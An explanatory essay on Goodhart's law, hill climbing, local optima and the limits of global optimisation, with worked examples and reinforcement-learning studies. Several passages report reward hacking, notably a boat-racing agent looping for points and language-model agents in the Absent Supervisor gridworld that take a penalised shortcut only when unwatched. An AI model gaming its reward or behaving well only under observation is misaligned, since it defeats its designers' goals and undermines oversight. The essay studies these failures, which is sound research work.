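# Goodhart's law and local optima: why an optimiser cannot tell a true maximum from a proxy peak

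## Goals, proxies and search: the background

Optimisation is the search, within a set of options, for one that scores highly on some function. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, describes most optimisation in roughly this way. The options might be routes for a delivery van, designs for a wing, or settings of the millions of numbers inside a neural network. A search can stop at a local optimum, an option that scores higher than everything close by but lower than the best one available. The function can also be a poor proxy for what the person running the search wanted, in which case a high score may mean very little. This problem is known as Goodhart's law.

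The goal, written V, is what somebody wants, as a function of the options. The proxy, written U, is the measurable function that the search optimises in place of V. People use a proxy because measuring V at every option may take too much time or money, or because nobody may know how to write V down. For the second case, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about machine-learning systems that surprised the people who built them, gives the example of a suitably polite tone in conversation. It adds that success can be too rare to learn from. A research project scored only on its final breakthrough would score zero almost all the way through, and the zeros would not show which way to go.

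### Hill climbing, peaks and basins

When there are few options, one can score them all and take the best, but usually there are far too many. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field submitted in 1960, Minsky estimated that a full search would involve about 10⁴⁰ move choices in checkers and 10¹²⁰ in chess. A search that cannot cover every option has to use earlier results to guide later trials. Minsky pointed out that this requires both a way to tell which of two results is better and some structure on the space of options, a sense in which one option lies near another, so that a good result suggests where to try next.

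*The Connectivity of NK Landscapes' Basins* (2008), a study of randomly generated test problems, sets out the usual formal version. A landscape consists of a set of options, a rule that assigns each option its neighbours, and a function that gives each option a score, which one can picture as its height. Hill climbing on such a landscape works like this:

1. Start at some option.
2. Score all of its neighbours.
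3. If the best neighbour scores higher than the present option, move there and go back to step 2.
4. If no neighbour scores higher, stop.

The climb stops at a local maximum, or peak, which is an option that scores at least as high as all its neighbours. Some definitions require it to score strictly higher, which matters only where neighbours tie. The global maximum is the option with the highest score overall. It is always a peak, but a landscape can have many other peaks, and step 4 treats them all the same way.

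The basin of a peak is the set of starting points from which a given search ends at that peak. If the climber always moves to the best neighbour, the basins divide the whole set of options without overlap, as *Local Optima Networks of the Quadratic Assignment Problem* (2011) notes. The starting point therefore determines where the climb ends. If the climber takes the first better neighbour it finds, chance can lead it from the same start to different peaks. *First-improvement vs. Best-improvement Local Optima Networks of NK Landscapes* (2012) deals with that case by giving each start a probability of ending at each peak. A start belongs to a peak's basin if that probability is above zero, so basins can overlap, and the size of a basin is the sum of the probabilities of reaching its peak from each start.

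In many problems the options vary smoothly, so the search can follow the slope instead of comparing neighbouring options. Barto, in *Learning as Hillclimbing*, writes the step as a move from x to x + η∇f(x). Here ∇f(x) is the gradient, which points in the direction where f rises most steeply, and η helps set the length of the step. The climb stops when the gradient is zero. Barto calls any such point a local maximum, a slight simplification because the gradient is also zero on flat ground and at the bottom of a valley. In a neural network, η is called the "learning rate", and training usually follows the slope of an error downhill instead. If η is too large, a step can carry the search past the peak to a point lower than where it started.

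Minsky saw the appeal of hill climbing because the effort of finding the uphill direction grows, in a sense, only in proportion to the number of parameters. He also saw that a climber could get stuck on a peak that was not a satisfactory optimum, and would then have to be forced to try larger steps. But he doubted that this "false-peak problem" was the main obstacle. He thought that on really hard problems the score is mostly flat with sudden jumps, so a climber taking small steps wanders without learning anything, and the difficulty is finding any significant peak at all.

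Minsky assumed throughout that the function was the one he wanted to maximise, and his false peaks were its lower peaks.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, joined the Bank of England in 1968, and his law grew out of an embarrassment there that he describes in a memoir, *Whither Now?* The Bank had asked him to find out whether incomes and interest rates could be used to predict how much money the British public would want to hold. The results, which came out in 1970, suggested a fairly stable relation, both for a narrow measure of money and for a broad one that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred the broad measure as its main gauge of monetary conditions. It also used the finding to argue for ending direct controls on bank lending, on the grounds that if demand for money was stable and responded to interest rates, adjusting the rates would be enough.

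A new regime along those lines began in 1971. Over the next two years broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the relation broke down within a couple of years of being estimated. The relation for narrow money, which the Bank had not made its main gauge, held up. Goodhart noticed that such relations became unreliable in most developed countries in 1972–74, but that the worst breakdown almost always affected the relation for the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

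He turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a paper for a 1975 conference in Australia. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, which says that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

The British episode is only suggestive evidence. Critics blamed it on lax monetary policy, but Goodhart himself attributes much of it to the new regime, under which banks competed for deposits by offering better interest rates. At the height of the competition, some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money, which raised the Bank's chosen measure without funding any purchase or investment.

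Most people know the law in the shorter form that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's version is about a relation between quantities that breaks down under pressure, while Strathern's is about the measure alone and doesn't specify how the measure gets worse or by how much.

Manheim and Garrabrant try to fill that gap. They define a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation makes the statistical relation between goal and proxy collapse, and they distinguish four mechanisms:

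- **Regressional:** the proxy is an imperfect measure of the goal, so anyone who selects for a high proxy also selects for the error in it.
- **Extremal:** selection pushes the system into a region where the relation that people observed under ordinary conditions no longer holds.
- **Causal:** whoever wants the proxy to rise intervenes to raise it, and the intervention itself breaks the link with the goal.
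- **Adversarial:** another agent, with aims of its own, responds to the choice of proxy in a way that spoils it.

Demski and Garrabrant give everyday examples of two of these. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a team less able than one would expect from its height (regressional). A person who carries an umbrella to make it rain has mistaken a correlation for a cause (causal). The usual example of the adversarial kind, possibly a legend, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Demski and Garrabrant also suggest that, as optimisation power increases, the four kinds tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. They present this as a rough ordering and do not measure it.

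Machine learning supplies cases that are easier to interpret than the British economy of 1973. Dharna and colleagues describe one from 2016, in which Amodei and colleagues trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. They wanted the boat to finish the race and assumed that the game's score would reflect its progress, so they used the score as the reward. But the score also goes up when a boat hits targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

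The extremal mechanism fits best of the four. People who play the game normally collect points on their way to the finish, but the agent found a situation where it could collect points without finishing. Dharna and colleagues add that the fault lies in the course layout as well as the reward. The agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or if there had been no lagoon. Someone who checked only the scoring rule could easily have approved it.

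### Thirteen options

This invented example is small enough that a reader can follow both functions at every step. It has thirteen options in a row, x = 0 to 12, and each option's neighbours are those directly to its left and right.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal V | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
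| Proxy U | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

The goal V is highest at x = 7, where it reaches 8, while the proxy U is highest at x = 9. The two rows are identical from x = 0 to x = 6, so anyone who tested the proxy on only those seven options would find no error. Across all thirteen options, the correlation between U and V is about 0.5, a level people often accept in a proxy.

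Suppose the climber measures only U and starts at x = 5, where U is 2. The neighbouring points score 1 and 5, so it moves to x = 6, and then to 7, 8 and 9. At x = 9 the neighbours score 8 and 6, both below its current score of 9, so it stops. During the climb, U goes 2, 5, 7, 8, 9, while V goes 2, 5, 8, 6, 3. The goal rises with the proxy for two steps, then falls as the proxy keeps rising. Researchers call this pattern Goodharting.

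The same procedure from every possible start gives three resting points.

| Climb of U ends at | Starting points | U there | V there |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 0 to 4 | 4 | 4 |
| x = 9 | 5 to 10 | 9 | 3 |
| x = 11 | 11 and 12 | 7 | 1 |

No start ends at x = 7. Even a climber that starts there leaves, because the proxy score is 7 at x = 7 and 8 at x = 8. All three resting points are proxy peaks, meaning peaks of U that are not the global maximum of V. Of these, x = 9 is the global maximum of U, while x = 2 and x = 11 are only local maxima. The best of the three by the goal is x = 2, which has the lowest proxy score. Anyone who ran the climb from many starts and kept the result with the highest proxy score would therefore choose x = 9 and discard x = 2.

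A climber that checks left and right in random order and takes the first better neighbour gets almost the same results. Only two starts change. Starting from x = 4, it may now end at 2 or 9, and from x = 10, at 9 or 11. The basins, which held 5, 6 and 2 options, now hold 4.5, 6 and 2.5 on average, and still no other start leads to x = 7.

The options x = 7 and x = 11 both have a proxy score of 7, but their goal values are 8 and 1 respectively. A rule that accepted any option with a proxy score of 7 or more (a satisficing rule) would accept either. The climber moves on from x = 7 because a neighbouring option has a proxy score of 8, but it stops at x = 11, without using V, because the neighbours there score only 6 and 5.

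## Two ways to stop at the wrong peak: poor search and a wrong objective

The climber in the thirteen-option example can stop at x = 2, 9 or 11, but none of these maximises V. Two faults can produce a result like this, separately or together.

An exploration failure occurs when the search stops at an option x whose proxy score is below the highest available, so that U(x) < max U. The proxy is misspecified when at least one option with the highest U falls short of the highest V. A different start or a longer search might avoid an exploration failure, but misspecification exists before any search begins because it depends only on U and V.

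Crossing the two gives four cases. The full example fills only the right-hand column below, because U is highest at x = 9 and V at x = 7, wherever the climber stops. The left-hand column comes from a cut-down version with only options 0 to 6, where U and V agree everywhere and are both highest at x = 6.

| | Top of U is the top of V | Top of U is not the top of V |
|---|---|---|
| **Search reached the top of U** | Neither failure: x = 6 (cut-down version) | Misspecification only: x = 9 |
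| **Search stopped short of it** | Exploration failure only: x = 2 (cut-down version) | Both: x = 11 and x = 2 |

The climber at x = 11 suffers from both failures. Its proxy score is 7 when 9 is available, and the option that scores 9 is the wrong one. The same is true at x = 2, although that case is easy to mistake for a plain exploration failure because U and V agree at every option nearby. In the cut-down version, it is a plain exploration failure. The options at the far end of the row move it to another cell, but a climber at x = 2 never visits them.

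### The pit experiment

In *Q-Learning Lab*, Jueng (2026) describes a teaching tool for reinforcement learning and uses it to produce the two failures separately. The agent starts in one corner of a 25-cell grid. Reaching the goal in the opposite corner gives a reward of +10. Entering either of two pits gives −10 and ends the episode, and each ordinary step gives −0.1.

The agent learns by Q-learning. It keeps a table of estimates of the total reward that will follow each move from each cell. After every move it shifts the estimate towards the reward it has just received plus the best estimate at the next cell, multiplied by a discount factor of 0.95. It usually takes the move with the highest estimate, but 30 per cent of the time it moves at random.

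Jueng then changed only the reward for falling into a pit. The agent ended in a pit in all ten training runs at +5 and in all ten at +20. To tell the two cases apart, Jueng computed the best policy for each by value iteration, a procedure that repeatedly updates the value of every cell using the known rules of the grid until the values stop changing.

The result is easy to check by hand. The shortest route to the goal takes eight steps and the shortest route to a pit takes four. If R is the pit reward, the two routes are worth, from the start:

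- goal: 10 × 0.95⁷ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) ≈ 6.38
- pit: R × 0.95³ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) ≈ 0.857R − 0.285

At R = 5 the pit is worth about 4.0, so the optimal policy still leads to the goal. The routes are equally good at R ≈ 7.77. Above that, the optimal policy itself leads to a pit, which is worth 16.86 at R = 20.

So the agent at +5 fails to explore enough, while the agent at +20 has found the best policy for a misspecified reward. Jueng attributes the +5 result to the pits, which are closer than the goal and end the episode, so the agent rarely gets far enough to learn what the goal is worth. Researchers call a reward deceptive when its slope leads away from its highest point. Jueng admits first misreading the +5 case as reward hacking, which means exploiting a badly written reward.

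That misreading is understandable, because the same learner reaches the goal when the pits are at −10. Changing them to +5 therefore caused the failure, even though it left the best policy unchanged. Some definitions would count this change as misspecification. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, applies the term whenever a proxy fails to preserve the order of preference that the intended goal implies. The original reward ranks falling into a pit below wandering forever, and the +5 version reverses them. This broader definition covers more of what can mislead a search on its way up, but it would count nearly all proxies as misspecified. The narrower definition used here depends on where a perfect search would end, which someone needs to know before trying to improve the search.

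Jueng could answer that question only because value iteration was feasible on a grid with 25 cells, four moves and rules that Jueng wrote. Watching the agent doesn't answer it, and a score of 4.0 looks like a failure only to someone who knows that 6.38 is available. A language model that writes 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible outputs, and nobody can compute which would score highest.

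Even in a large problem, finding a single option that scores higher can sometimes prove an exploration failure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, recommends checking whether a scripted expert can solve the task before changing the algorithm. In the +5 grid, a script that walked the eight steps to the goal would be enough to prove the failure.

Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compares the trained policy's performance with the best 5 per cent of the episodes the agent generated, and finds that the best episodes are two to three times better. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game known for rewards that are hard to find, the policy's average score stayed near zero although it had produced many high-scoring episodes. The agent had found good behaviour but failed to learn from it. A comparison with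 the true optimum would not distinguish this from a failure to find good behaviour. But Berseth's method would miss the failure in the +5 grid, because every training episode there ended in a pit and the agent's history contains nothing better.

### The trained system, its objective and the goal

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make a similar distinction for machine learning in general. They think people in the field assume, without examining it, that training produces a system that does as well as possible on its training objective. They call this the Objective Satisfaction Assumption and argue that three kinds of error make it false in practice. A network of limited size may be unable to represent the best possible function (approximation error). The training data are only a sample of the situations the system will be used in (estimation error). The training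 procedure may not find the best settings even for those data (optimisation error).

Maier and colleagues argue that even if all three errors were zero, a gap would remain between the objective and what the developer wanted. A training objective has to be an explicit function, while human preferences are vague, depend on context and differ from person to person. Bounding the training errors therefore does not bound this gap, and a system could be almost perfect on its objective and still arbitrarily far from what the developer wanted.

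Misspecification, as defined above, falls in the gap between the objective and the goal. Exploration failure covers only part of the gap between the system and the objective, roughly the optimisation error. Estimation error is harder to place. Maier and colleagues mention image classifiers that learn to associate insects with the leaves behind them and then fail on insects photographed against other backgrounds. If U is accuracy on the training photographs, the classifier may well have maximised U, and U is misspecified. If U is accuracy on all the photographs the classifier will ever be given, it has fallen short of the maximum. Maier and colleagues accept that one can count estimation error as a second source of misspecification. Anyone using the table therefore has to specify U first.

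They also treat each of the three errors as zero or more, but optimisation error can be negative. They measure it over all situations, and the settings that do best on the training data may not do best there. Stopping training early can therefore give a better system.

### A trick that is easy to find and overpaid

In Jueng's grid, one number determines which failure occurs, but other cases mix the two. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes small environments in which the agent sees a reward while a hidden performance function measures what the designers wanted. In one of them, Absent Supervisor, the agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. A short cut crosses a tile that deducts 30 points, but only when a supervisor is present. This happens in half the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The hidden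 function deducts the 30 points either way. The best policy under the visible reward is therefore to take the short cut when unwatched and the long way round when watched.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of these environments. The models found the shortcut immediately and settled on it. Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploration failure and attribute it to the models' initial competence, since a model that can already read the grid goes straight for the nearest reward and never tries the safe path.

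Their results suggest both poor search and a wrong objective, in different episodes. Two of the three runs with 7 billion parameters reached a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. With 14 billion parameters, the figures were about 40 and 25. The difference is 15 in each case, as expected if the model takes the shortcut in every unwatched episode and so avoids a 30-point penalty half the time. The shortcut earns the most visible reward in those episodes, so the fault there lies in the reward.

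In the watched episodes, however, a model that always took the short cut would lose 15 points on average and could not score above 35. The largest model scored about 40, so it must have gone the long way round in at least some of them. The smaller model's score of 25 fits a model that usually did not. That would be an exploration failure, because the long way scores higher whenever the supervisor is there. On this reading, the larger model searched better and learned to behave well only when watched. This is only a plausible interpretation, because the figures are approximate and Çağatan and Zhao stopped the largest run before it had converged.

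It also changes how to interpret one of Çağatan and Zhao's tests. They prompted a model to consider unexplored regions and question the obvious move. The model explored more at first, then found the short cut and settled on it as before. They take this as evidence that exploration prompts do not fix the problem. But in the unwatched episodes, even a perfect search would end at the short cut.

Boat Race, a grid version of the CoastRunners game, is even harder to classify, because the trick and the intended behaviour score the same. The track is a ring of eight cells, four of them marked with arrows. Each step subtracts 1 point, and entering an arrow cell in the arrow's direction adds 3. A full lap earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points in eight steps. Stepping on and off a single arrow earns 3 − 2 = 1 point in two steps. Both earn half a point per step, or 25 points in the 50-step episodes that Çağatan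 and Zhao used.

Their models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step on and off one arrow and scored about 22. A much larger model, with no training on the task, drove laps and scored 24. Çağatan and Zhao again call this an exploration failure because the trained models never sampled a lap. Exploration may have failed, but even if the models had sampled a lap, training would barely have favoured it, because both behaviours earn nearly the same proxy reward. The problem is therefore mainly a misspecified objective.

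A different experiment supports that view. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) trained ten policies to drive laps properly, using the true measure of progress because a policy trained on the proxy reward "discovers the exploit by itself". Changing the objective was not quite enough. The experiment also needed a carefully chosen discount factor, because an agent that discounted future reward too heavily failed to learn the loop.

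### Different cures

A better search can fix an exploration failure without any change to the objective. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) reports a clear example of such a failure in a task where the agent has to follow a hidden path. The experimenters added a small penalty for each step off the path. A perfect agent never leaves the path, so the penalty didn't change the best policy, but the success rate fell to zero for every type of network they tried. Until time ran out, the agents stayed on ground they had already found to be safe.

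The experimenters then added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations. For two of the network types, success returned to between 55 and 60 per cent, its level before the penalty. One network was tested with two versions of the bonus, one 2.6 times the size of the penalty and the other 0.3 times. Both worked equally well, so the bonus was not simply cancelling the penalty.

When the objective is wrong, a better search can make matters worse. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) examined nine combinations of environment and faulty reward, mostly by varying the size of the network. More capable agents tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of the nine combinations, the true reward dropped sharply once the agent passed some threshold of capability. In Jueng's +20 grid, more exploration would achieve nothing, because the agent has already found the optimal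 policy.

The thirteen-option example shows what each cure does to a climber that has already stopped. The entries are values of V.

| Climber at | Now | Perfect search of U | Same climb, following V | Perfect search of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| x = 9 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| x = 11 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 8 |

A perfect search of U takes every climber to x = 9, which raises V for the one at x = 11 and lowers it for the one at x = 2. Replacing U with V lets the climbers at x = 9 and x = 11 reach x = 7, because V slopes upward from both of them to that point. The climber at x = 2 stays where it is because V also has a peak there, so it needs both a better search and the correct objective. The climber at x = 11 is also affected by both failures, but correcting the objective happens to be enough.

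A climber that follows V never lowers V, but one that searches U more thoroughly can. This is a reason to correct the objective before improving the search. Usually, though, nobody can supply V. Maier and colleagues argue instead for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems, because no one can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to lower V. Such a limit deliberately accepts an exploration failure. It would help a climber that started at x = 5 and happened to stop after two steps, at x = 7, but not one that started at x = 12, which never comes near a good option.

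## Why a search cannot know that its peak is the highest

If the objective is right, so that U and V agree at every option, the search can fail only by stopping at a lower peak. In general, it can't detect when it has done so.

The thirteen-option row shows the problem if we treat U as the goal for now. A climber that starts at x = 5 and stops at x = 9 scores the options from 4 to 10 and never scores the other six. If the score at x = 12 were 100 instead of 5, the climber would make the same moves, get the same seven scores and still stop at x = 9, which is the highest option in the original row but would be 91 points below the highest in the altered one.

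### The hidden bump

With thirteen options, one can simply score the other six. When the options vary smoothly there are always infinitely many left, and the argument goes like this:

1. When the search stops, it has measured the function at finitely many points. It may have measured the slope there too.
2. Finitely many points leave gaps, meaning regions that contain no measured point.
3. Take a second function that is identical to the first outside one of these gaps but has a tall, narrow bump inside it, higher than anything the search has found.
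4. The search chooses each new point from its earlier measurements. These are the same for both functions, so it visits the same points in the same order.
5. It therefore stops at the same place, with the same score, whether or not the bump is there.

For example, the function f(x) = 1 − (x − 0.3)² on the interval from 0 to 1 peaks at x = 0.3 with a score of 1. A search might measure its value and slope at 101 points spaced 0.01 apart. Adding 5(1 − ((x − 0.705)/0.004)²)² wherever x lies within 0.004 of 0.705 raises the score at x = 0.705 to about 5.84 but changes none of those measurements. The new function has no jumps or corners, because the added term and its slope are both zero at the edges of that strip. Halving the spacing would reveal this bump, because one of the new points falls at 0.705, but a narrower bump would fit between the new points.

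Anyone who rejects the conclusion must also reject one of the steps. Step 1 does not apply to a search that never stops, and step 4, as written, does not apply to one that picks points at random. Prior knowledge of the function may rule out the bump in step 3.

### Searching for ever, or at random

Baritompa and Stephens (1996; journal version Stephens and Baritompa, 1998) examined the first two escapes in *Global Optimization Requires Global Information*. They let a method use any local information, meaning anything that depends only on the function's behaviour at and immediately around the measured points, such as values, slopes, higher derivatives, or a curve fitted through the samples. They assume only that the class of possible functions is rich enough to allow a large change in a tiny region with no change elsewhere. The continuous functions and the infinitely differentiable functions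 both form such a class.

They first prove that a deterministic method finds the global optimum value of every function in such a class if and only if its sample points are always dense, meaning that it eventually samples a point in every region, however small. The proof uses the hidden bump. If the method never samples some region of some function, it will miss a bump added there.

Their second result is that no deterministic method can guarantee that its samples will converge only to global optimisers. A method that never overlooks a peak has to keep sampling every part of the space, so its samples never settle in one place. The best score it has found will approach the maximum if the function is continuous, but the samples never show how far below the maximum that score still is.

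Choosing points at random makes failure probable rather than certain. Baritompa and Stephens prove that a randomised method finds the optimum of every function with probability at least p only if, on every function and for each point, it has at least that probability of sampling at the point or arbitrarily close to it. For any method that stops after finitely many steps, there is always a function on which its chance of success is as small as one likes. For example, a thousand points drawn uniformly from the unit interval have at most one chance in a thousand of hitting a bump one millionth wide. The result also covers simulated annealing as people run it in practice.

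Random sampling can guarantee a high chance of finding a point in the best 5 per cent of the space. Each uniform draw misses that part with probability 0.95, so 90 draws include at least one such point with a probability of about 99 per cent, for any function in any number of dimensions. But a point in the best 5 per cent can still score poorly. In the example above, the bump takes up only 0.8 per cent of the interval, so x = 0.3 is in the best 5 per cent with a score of 1, although a score of 5.84 is available. Of all the 100-word texts that a language model could produce, the best 5 per cent would still be almost entirely gibberish.

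### A limit on how fast the function can change

To rule out the bump, one needs to know something that the samples do not contain. A simple example is a limit L on how much the function can change per unit of distance, known as a Lipschitz constant:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L |x − y| for all x and y.

Let a and b be neighbouring samples, with x somewhere between them. The function can rise by at most L(x − a) on the way from a to x, and by at most L(b − x) on the way from b. So

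- f(x) ≤ f(a) + L(x − a)
- f(x) ≤ f(b) + L(b − x)

Adding the two lines and halving gives

f(x) ≤ (f(a) + f(b))/2 + L(b − a)/2.

If L is 10 and the samples are 0.01 apart, the function can exceed the average of two neighbouring samples by at most 0.05. In the earlier example no sample scored above 1, so the same 101 measurements now prove that no point scores above 1.05, which rules out the bump of height 5.

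The same reasoning works on the thirteen options, because no two neighbours in the row for U differ by more than 3. With this limit, a climber at x = 9 can rule out every option except 0, 1 and 12 as a possible improvement on its score of 9. Scoring x = 1 gives 2, so x = 0 can score at most 5. Scoring x = 12 gives 5. After nine of the thirteen possible measurements, the climber has proved that its peak is the highest.

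Shubert and Piyavskii introduced this approach in 1972, as Malherbe and Vayatis recount in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017). The paper's own method, LIPO, draws candidate points at random and uses the earlier samples to compute an upper bound on each candidate's score. It measures a candidate only if that bound is at least as high as the best score so far. Malherbe and Vayatis prove that the points passing this test are exactly those that could still be the maximum.

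In one dimension, the guarantee requires few samples. Fawzi's Cambridge lecture notes, *Topics in Convex Optimisation* (2019), give the grid spacing needed for a tolerance ε as 2ε/L. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the spacing is 0.02, so 50 samples at 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99 are enough. Every point of the interval is then within 0.01 of a sample, and the function can't change by more than 0.1 over that distance.

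In ten dimensions, with distance measured by the largest difference in any coordinate, each sample covers a small cube with sides of 0.02. Filling the unit cube takes 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, samples, which would need around 3,000 years at a million measurements a second.

No method does better than the plain grid in the worst case. Nesterov (2012) proves this in *Lecture 1* by imagining an adversary, a "resisting oracle", that answers 0 to every query and decides what the function was only after the method has stopped. If the method made fewer than 50¹⁰ queries, at least one of the small cubes contains none of them. The adversary can put a bump of height 0.1 there without breaking the limit on L, and every answer it gave remains true. (Nesterov minimises, so he uses a dip instead of a bump.)

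The worst functions are rather artificial. Malherbe and Vayatis describe them as almost constant except for a spike, and show that LIPO's error shrinks exponentially with the number of samples on functions that fall away steadily from a single peak. *Branching Adaptive Surrogate Search Optimization (BASSO)* (Maneekul, Zabinsky and Pedrielli, 2025) gives conditions under which the expected number of measurements grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. One condition essentially requires the search not to concentrate on regions that lack the global optimum. Maneekul and colleagues accept that satisfying the conditions completely is impractical.

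All of this depends on knowing L, which can't be determined from the samples. The steepest slope between any two samples shows only that L is at least that large. In the earlier example, no two of the 101 samples give a slope above 1.4, but the bump has slopes of about 1,900. An estimate of L based on those samples would wrongly rule out the bump. Malherbe and Vayatis show that if L is finite but unknown, then for any method, any number of samples and any margin, there is a function on which the method almost certainly falls short of the maximum by at least that margin. Their version of LIPO that estimates L during the search performs well on standard test problems and eventually converges to the maximum, but the same result applies to it after any finite number of samples.

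### When a local peak must be global

Convexity is a much stronger piece of outside knowledge. For a search that climbs, the relevant property is concavity, which is convexity turned upside down. A function is concave if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes above the graph.

On a concave function, every local peak is global. Suppose x is a local peak and some distant y scores higher. The straight line from x to y rises all the way, and the graph is never below it. So there are points right next to x that score higher than x, which contradicts the assumption that x is a local peak. In terms of slopes, concavity means that

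f(y) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) for every y.

If the gradient at x is zero, the last term disappears, so no y can score above f(x). This follows because f is concave, which means that its value and gradient at x limit how high it can be everywhere else. For a general function, a zero gradient at x does not rule out higher points far away.

The saving is enormous. Nesterov shows that a simple slope-following method comes within ε of the optimum after about (LR/ε)² steps, where R is the straight-line distance from the starting point to the optimum. From the centre of the ten-dimensional unit cube, R is at most about 1.58, so with L = 10 and ε = 0.1 as before, the method needs about 25,000 steps, compared with 10¹⁷ for the grid. The number of dimensions affects the formula only through R, a fact that *ORF523* (2013), a set of Princeton lecture notes, calls "astonishing". In one dimension the formula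 gives 2,500 steps, so the grid of 50 points is better.

As with L, samples can refute concavity but never confirm it. Three samples along a line refute it if the middle one lies below the straight line between the other two. Confirmation usually comes from the function's formula. For example, fitting a straight line by least squares is a convex problem whatever the data are.

Even a complete formula may not be enough, though. Nesterov considers the problem of dividing n stones with known whole-number weights into two piles of equal weight. This is NP-hard, which means nobody has an efficient method for all cases and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. He writes down a polynomial of degree four in n variables that is never negative and reaches zero exactly when the stones can be divided this way. Someone whose search on this polynomial stops above zero has its complete formula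 but may still have no practical way to find out whether a lower point exists.

### No free lunch

The arguments so far concern the worst function in a class, whereas Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorem concerns the average. As *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) presents it, every search method performs equally well when averaged over all functions from one finite set to another, with each function given equal weight. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) adds the condition that the methods must never measure the same option twice.

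A small case shows why a search cannot know that its peak is the highest. Suppose four options in a row each have a whole-number score from 0 to 9, which makes 10,000 possible functions, and a search has found scores of 3 and 7 at the first two. Of the 10,000 functions, 100 fit those two scores. Across these 100, the third and fourth options each take every value from 0 to 9 exactly ten times. A hill climber would try the third option next because the scores seem to be rising, but that trend doesn't help predict either remaining score.

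On that assumption, being at a peak gives no information about the unmeasured options either. The climber that stops at x = 11 in the thirteen-option row has measured three options and has a score of 7. If all scores from 0 to 9 were equally likely at the other ten, the chance that none of them beats 7 would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. That chance depends only on the score and the number of unmeasured options.

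The no-free-lunch result depends on weighting all functions equally, and most of them are pure noise. Igel and Toussaint state the condition more precisely in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. For a finite class of equally likely functions, the result holds if and only if the class is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the scores among the options always gives another function in the class. The class of rows in which neighbours differ by at most 3 fails this test, because a shuffle can put a 9 next to a 0. Igel and Toussaint report that only a negligible share of all possible classes pass, and they think the classes relevant in practice are unlikely to be among them. For functions on the real line, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* finds that no such theorem holds except in a few extreme cases.

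So the theorem gives little reason to doubt hill climbing on a real problem. The hidden bump is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't need noisy functions. Baritompa and Stephens's results apply in full to functions that can be differentiated any number of times, which are highly structured. But their results are about classes of functions too. Li (2026), in *Lecture 12*, points out that for any single function, the method that just outputs the right answer has no error. The difficulty comes from not knowing which function one has.

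### Do real searches meet bad peaks?

One objection is that large neural networks train well. Training reduces an error, or loss, so the equivalent of a low peak is a local minimum with a high loss. In practice, these minima seem to cause less trouble than the theory might suggest.

Researchers call a loss landscape benign if every local minimum is global, and some add a condition on saddle points, which are flat points where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) reviews a line of proofs, going back to Baldi and Hornik in 1989, that every local minimum is global in deep linear networks. These networks pass their input through several layers but can compute only linear functions. For them, as for a convex function, showing that a point is a local minimum is enough to prove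 that it is a global one.

*Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) also provides experimental evidence, from networks trained to satisfy a physical equation. None got stuck in a bad local minimum, even with layers only five units wide. According to the paper, the proofs rest on assumptions, so the question has to be answered empirically for realistic networks.

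Other networks do get stuck. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, trained a "student" network to copy a "teacher" network of the same type. When both had 17 hidden units, the student could in principle copy the teacher perfectly and reach a loss of zero. But from 10,000 random starts, many runs ended at one of several distinct higher losses. In these solutions, some of the student's units point in the opposite direction to the teacher's and the rest have adjusted to compensate, so no small change reduces the loss. Adding two hidden units suppressed most of these minima, and the final losses gathered near zero. This supports the view that large networks are less likely to get stuck, although Huang and colleagues found that some kinds of bad minimum can survive the extra width.

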